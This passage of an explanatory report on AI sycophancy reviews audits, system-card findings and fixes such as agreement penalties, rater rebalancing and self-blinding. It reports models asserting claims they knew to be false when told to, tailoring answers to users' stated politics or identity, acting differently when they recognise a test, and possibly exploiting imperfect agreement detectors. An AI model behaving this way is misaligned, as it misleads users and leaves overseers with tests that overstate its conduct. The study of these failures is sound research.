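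In their published methods, OpenAI varies the slant of the wording and Anthropic varies which side the request favors, but neither tells the model who is asking. Both methods could therefore miss the kind of shift in answers that academic audits found when only the asker changed.

Anthropic also reports on political even-handedness in its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates that model slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, is less reassuring about deference. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy toward users,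 because the model was deferring to whoever wrote the system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept users' claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. This is closer to identity-based tailoring, since the model's behavior depends on what users say about themselves.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's figures for the newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, so good results in its tests may overstate how well the model behaves with real users.

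### Changing who rates answers and how

A developer can have people rate answers to other people's questions instead of their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make models less sycophantic. But independent raters know less about what the user needs, so they can judge an explanation of the estate tax more easily than advice about a family's inheritance.

Another approach is to measure how people on each side see an answer. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers that more users trusted. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and use them to adjust their models.

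However, rating an answer as neutral is also a form of approval. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered a chatbot unbiased when it validated their opinions, so a model trained on such judgments could learn to tailor its answers to each user's views. One safeguard would be to have progressives and conservatives rate the same answer and reward it only if both groups consider it fair, so that the model gains nothing by writing an answer to please one side.

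Developers can also rebalance the comparisons they already have. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 80% of comparisons when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong, and users are right in 80% of the data. Raters then prefer agreement in 72% of all comparisons. Giving the cases where users are right and the cases where they are wrong equal total weight reduces this to 60%. A reward model that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would still favor agreement, but less strongly.

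Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of rebalancing, along with more representative groups of raters, but did not train a model to test either. The right weights may differ between datasets. As the stakes of a user's claim rose from low to high, raters' margin in favor of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Rebalancing also requires reliable labels for which claims are valid, and the model learns less from comparisons with reduced weights.

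When an AI judge supplies the reward, developers can rewrite its grading criteria. In the experiment with 20 values such as supportiveness, criteria that favored the opposite of each value lowered inappropriate agreement by about one point compared with neutral criteria. Because those criteria didn't target accuracy, criteria written to reward correct answers might do better.

### Penalizing agreement during training

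If the ratings still favor agreement, a developer can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with the user:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Their aim is a model that agrees no more often than the starting model did but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that the penalty that achieves this is

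λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of other answers)

where an answer's weight is e^(β × reward), as before. If the result is negative, training was not going to increase agreement, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier tax example, β was 2, and the reward was 1.0 for an answer that agreed with the asker's politics and 0.5 for one that didn't. The weights are e² and e¹, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 1, so the penalty is ½ × 1 = 0.5. Subtracting it from the agreeing answer's reward leaves both answers at 0.5, and training no longer favors either. Both users get the left position 70% of the time, as they did before training.

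| Penalty on agreement | Left position when a progressive asks | Left position when a conservative asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 79.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 86.4% |

A penalty of 1.0 reverses the tailoring, so that each user hears more of the *other* side than before training.

The right penalty preserves much of what the model learned from raters. It lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so a clear agreeing answer still scores higher than a muddled one. But the penalty only returns the model's rate of agreement to that of the starting model. If the starting model already took the left position with 80% of progressives and 60% of conservatives, the 20-point difference would remain. This is a serious limitation because the evidence suggests that much of a model's sycophancy can be present before preference training begins.

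Shapira and colleagues also define the penalty only for users who hold a false belief, so a developer would have to extend it to questions of value, as in the tax example. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest using a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. That penalty would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

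The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. A language model or a probe on the activations of the model being trained could do this, but users often imply their views instead of stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by dropping "you're right" and giving only facts that support the user.

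Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and used the adjusted reward to select the best of several answers. The selected answers were less sycophantic. This supports the basic idea, but a model in training would have far more opportunity to exploit the detector.

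Developers can also reward balance directly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, which would rule out agreeing with each side in turn. Under another, it isn't Claude's place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives", which could discourage corrections that a user needs. Anthropic describes the process as experimental.

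### Limiting what the model knows about the user

Once a model is in use, the simplest protection is to withhold information it might tailor its answers to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before a user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. They suggest that memory systems summarize profiles differently, restrict when a model sees them, or leave them out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94), so withholding profiles only for high-stakes questions would leave much of the problem.

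This also makes the assistant less useful for questions such as "Would this raise my taxes?" Software could supply the user's income and withhold their party membership, but it would need a way to decide which facts are relevant. Users would still reveal their politics in conversation.

Telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for leaving it out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor asked models to decide on things like loans and promotions as if they didn't know a person's race and gender. They compared these answers with the ones the same models gave when the prompt lacked that information. For GPT-4.1, the average difference in log-odds was 3.85 with no special instruction and 9.24 when the model was asked to imagine not knowing.

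A proposed alternative is *self-blinding*, which gives the model a tool for sending a rewritten question to a fresh copy of itself that can't see the original conversation. For the tax question, the copy would receive only "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", whether the user was progressive or conservative.

In the dispute test, the researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy's decision 79% of the time, and Qwen 85%. On average, both models favored the user much less than when they were only told to ignore the user's identity or to imagine not knowing it.

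Some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user, but 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The difference shows that the user's side still affected the decision when a blinded answer was available, but these percentages can't establish that the models were knowingly sycophantic. A developer could prevent the model from overriding the blinded copy by showing users the copy's answer directly.

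Rewriting the question well is harder. In the disputes, models rarely used the tool unprompted, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. In the race and gender tests, GPT-4.1's rewritten prompts never mentioned race or gender explicitly, but 18% to 33% of them still contained gendered pronouns, depending on the instruction. A rewrite meant to remove political cues might delete "I'm a conservative" but leave "death tax". It would also have to keep statements such as "I care more about equality than about growth", which the user may want the answer to take into account. Each extra call takes time and computing power.

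### When a correction goes too far

Christian and Mazor also told the models not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor. This overcorrected GPT-4.1, which went from favoring the user by 9.34 to disfavoring the user by 5.94 on the log-odds scale, while Qwen still strongly favored the user. Developers therefore need to test such instructions on each model separately.

An answer that shifts away from the user's view is also audience-dependent. Testers can detect this with paired prompts if they record the direction of each shift and don't let shifts toward some users' views cancel out shifts away from others'.

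A test should also include many correct claims. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a model agrees with 95% of their true claims and 30% of their false ones. If failing to agree with a true claim counts as a mistake, the model makes mistakes in 10% of its answers (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). A correction that lowered the two rates to 80% and 20% would raise the error rate to 20%. On a test with only false claims, the change would look like an improvement.

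Refusal can hide the same kind of failure. A model that declines every political question treats all users the same, including those who only want to know how much a tax would raise. OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals for this reason. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5.

### Publishing answers by type of asker

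In Titova's model, publishing every message removed the advantage of private messages. Publishing chatbot conversations would violate users' privacy, but auditors could create a similar public record by posing as different users and publishing the answers side by side. Törnberg and Schimmel argue for something close to this, in which researchers map a model's answers across realistic askers instead of giving it one position on a political scale.

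Such a record would be most useful if it included full answers and refusals as well as scores, so readers could make the comparison themselves. Auditors would have to repeat the work for each new release. Anthropic has published its test questions and grading instructions, and other researchers could easily add stated identities to them. But developers can train models to do well on published questions, so auditors should keep some questions private and make their prompts resemble ordinary conversations.

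Publicity restrains candidates because voters can punish them. Chatbot users may have less reason to object, since many prefer an assistant that agrees with them. But a progressive who sees that a conservative got the opposite answer to the same tax question learns that the assistant's agreement is poor evidence that she is right. Schools, employers and public agencies that choose an assistant for many people may also care more about consistency than a single user does.
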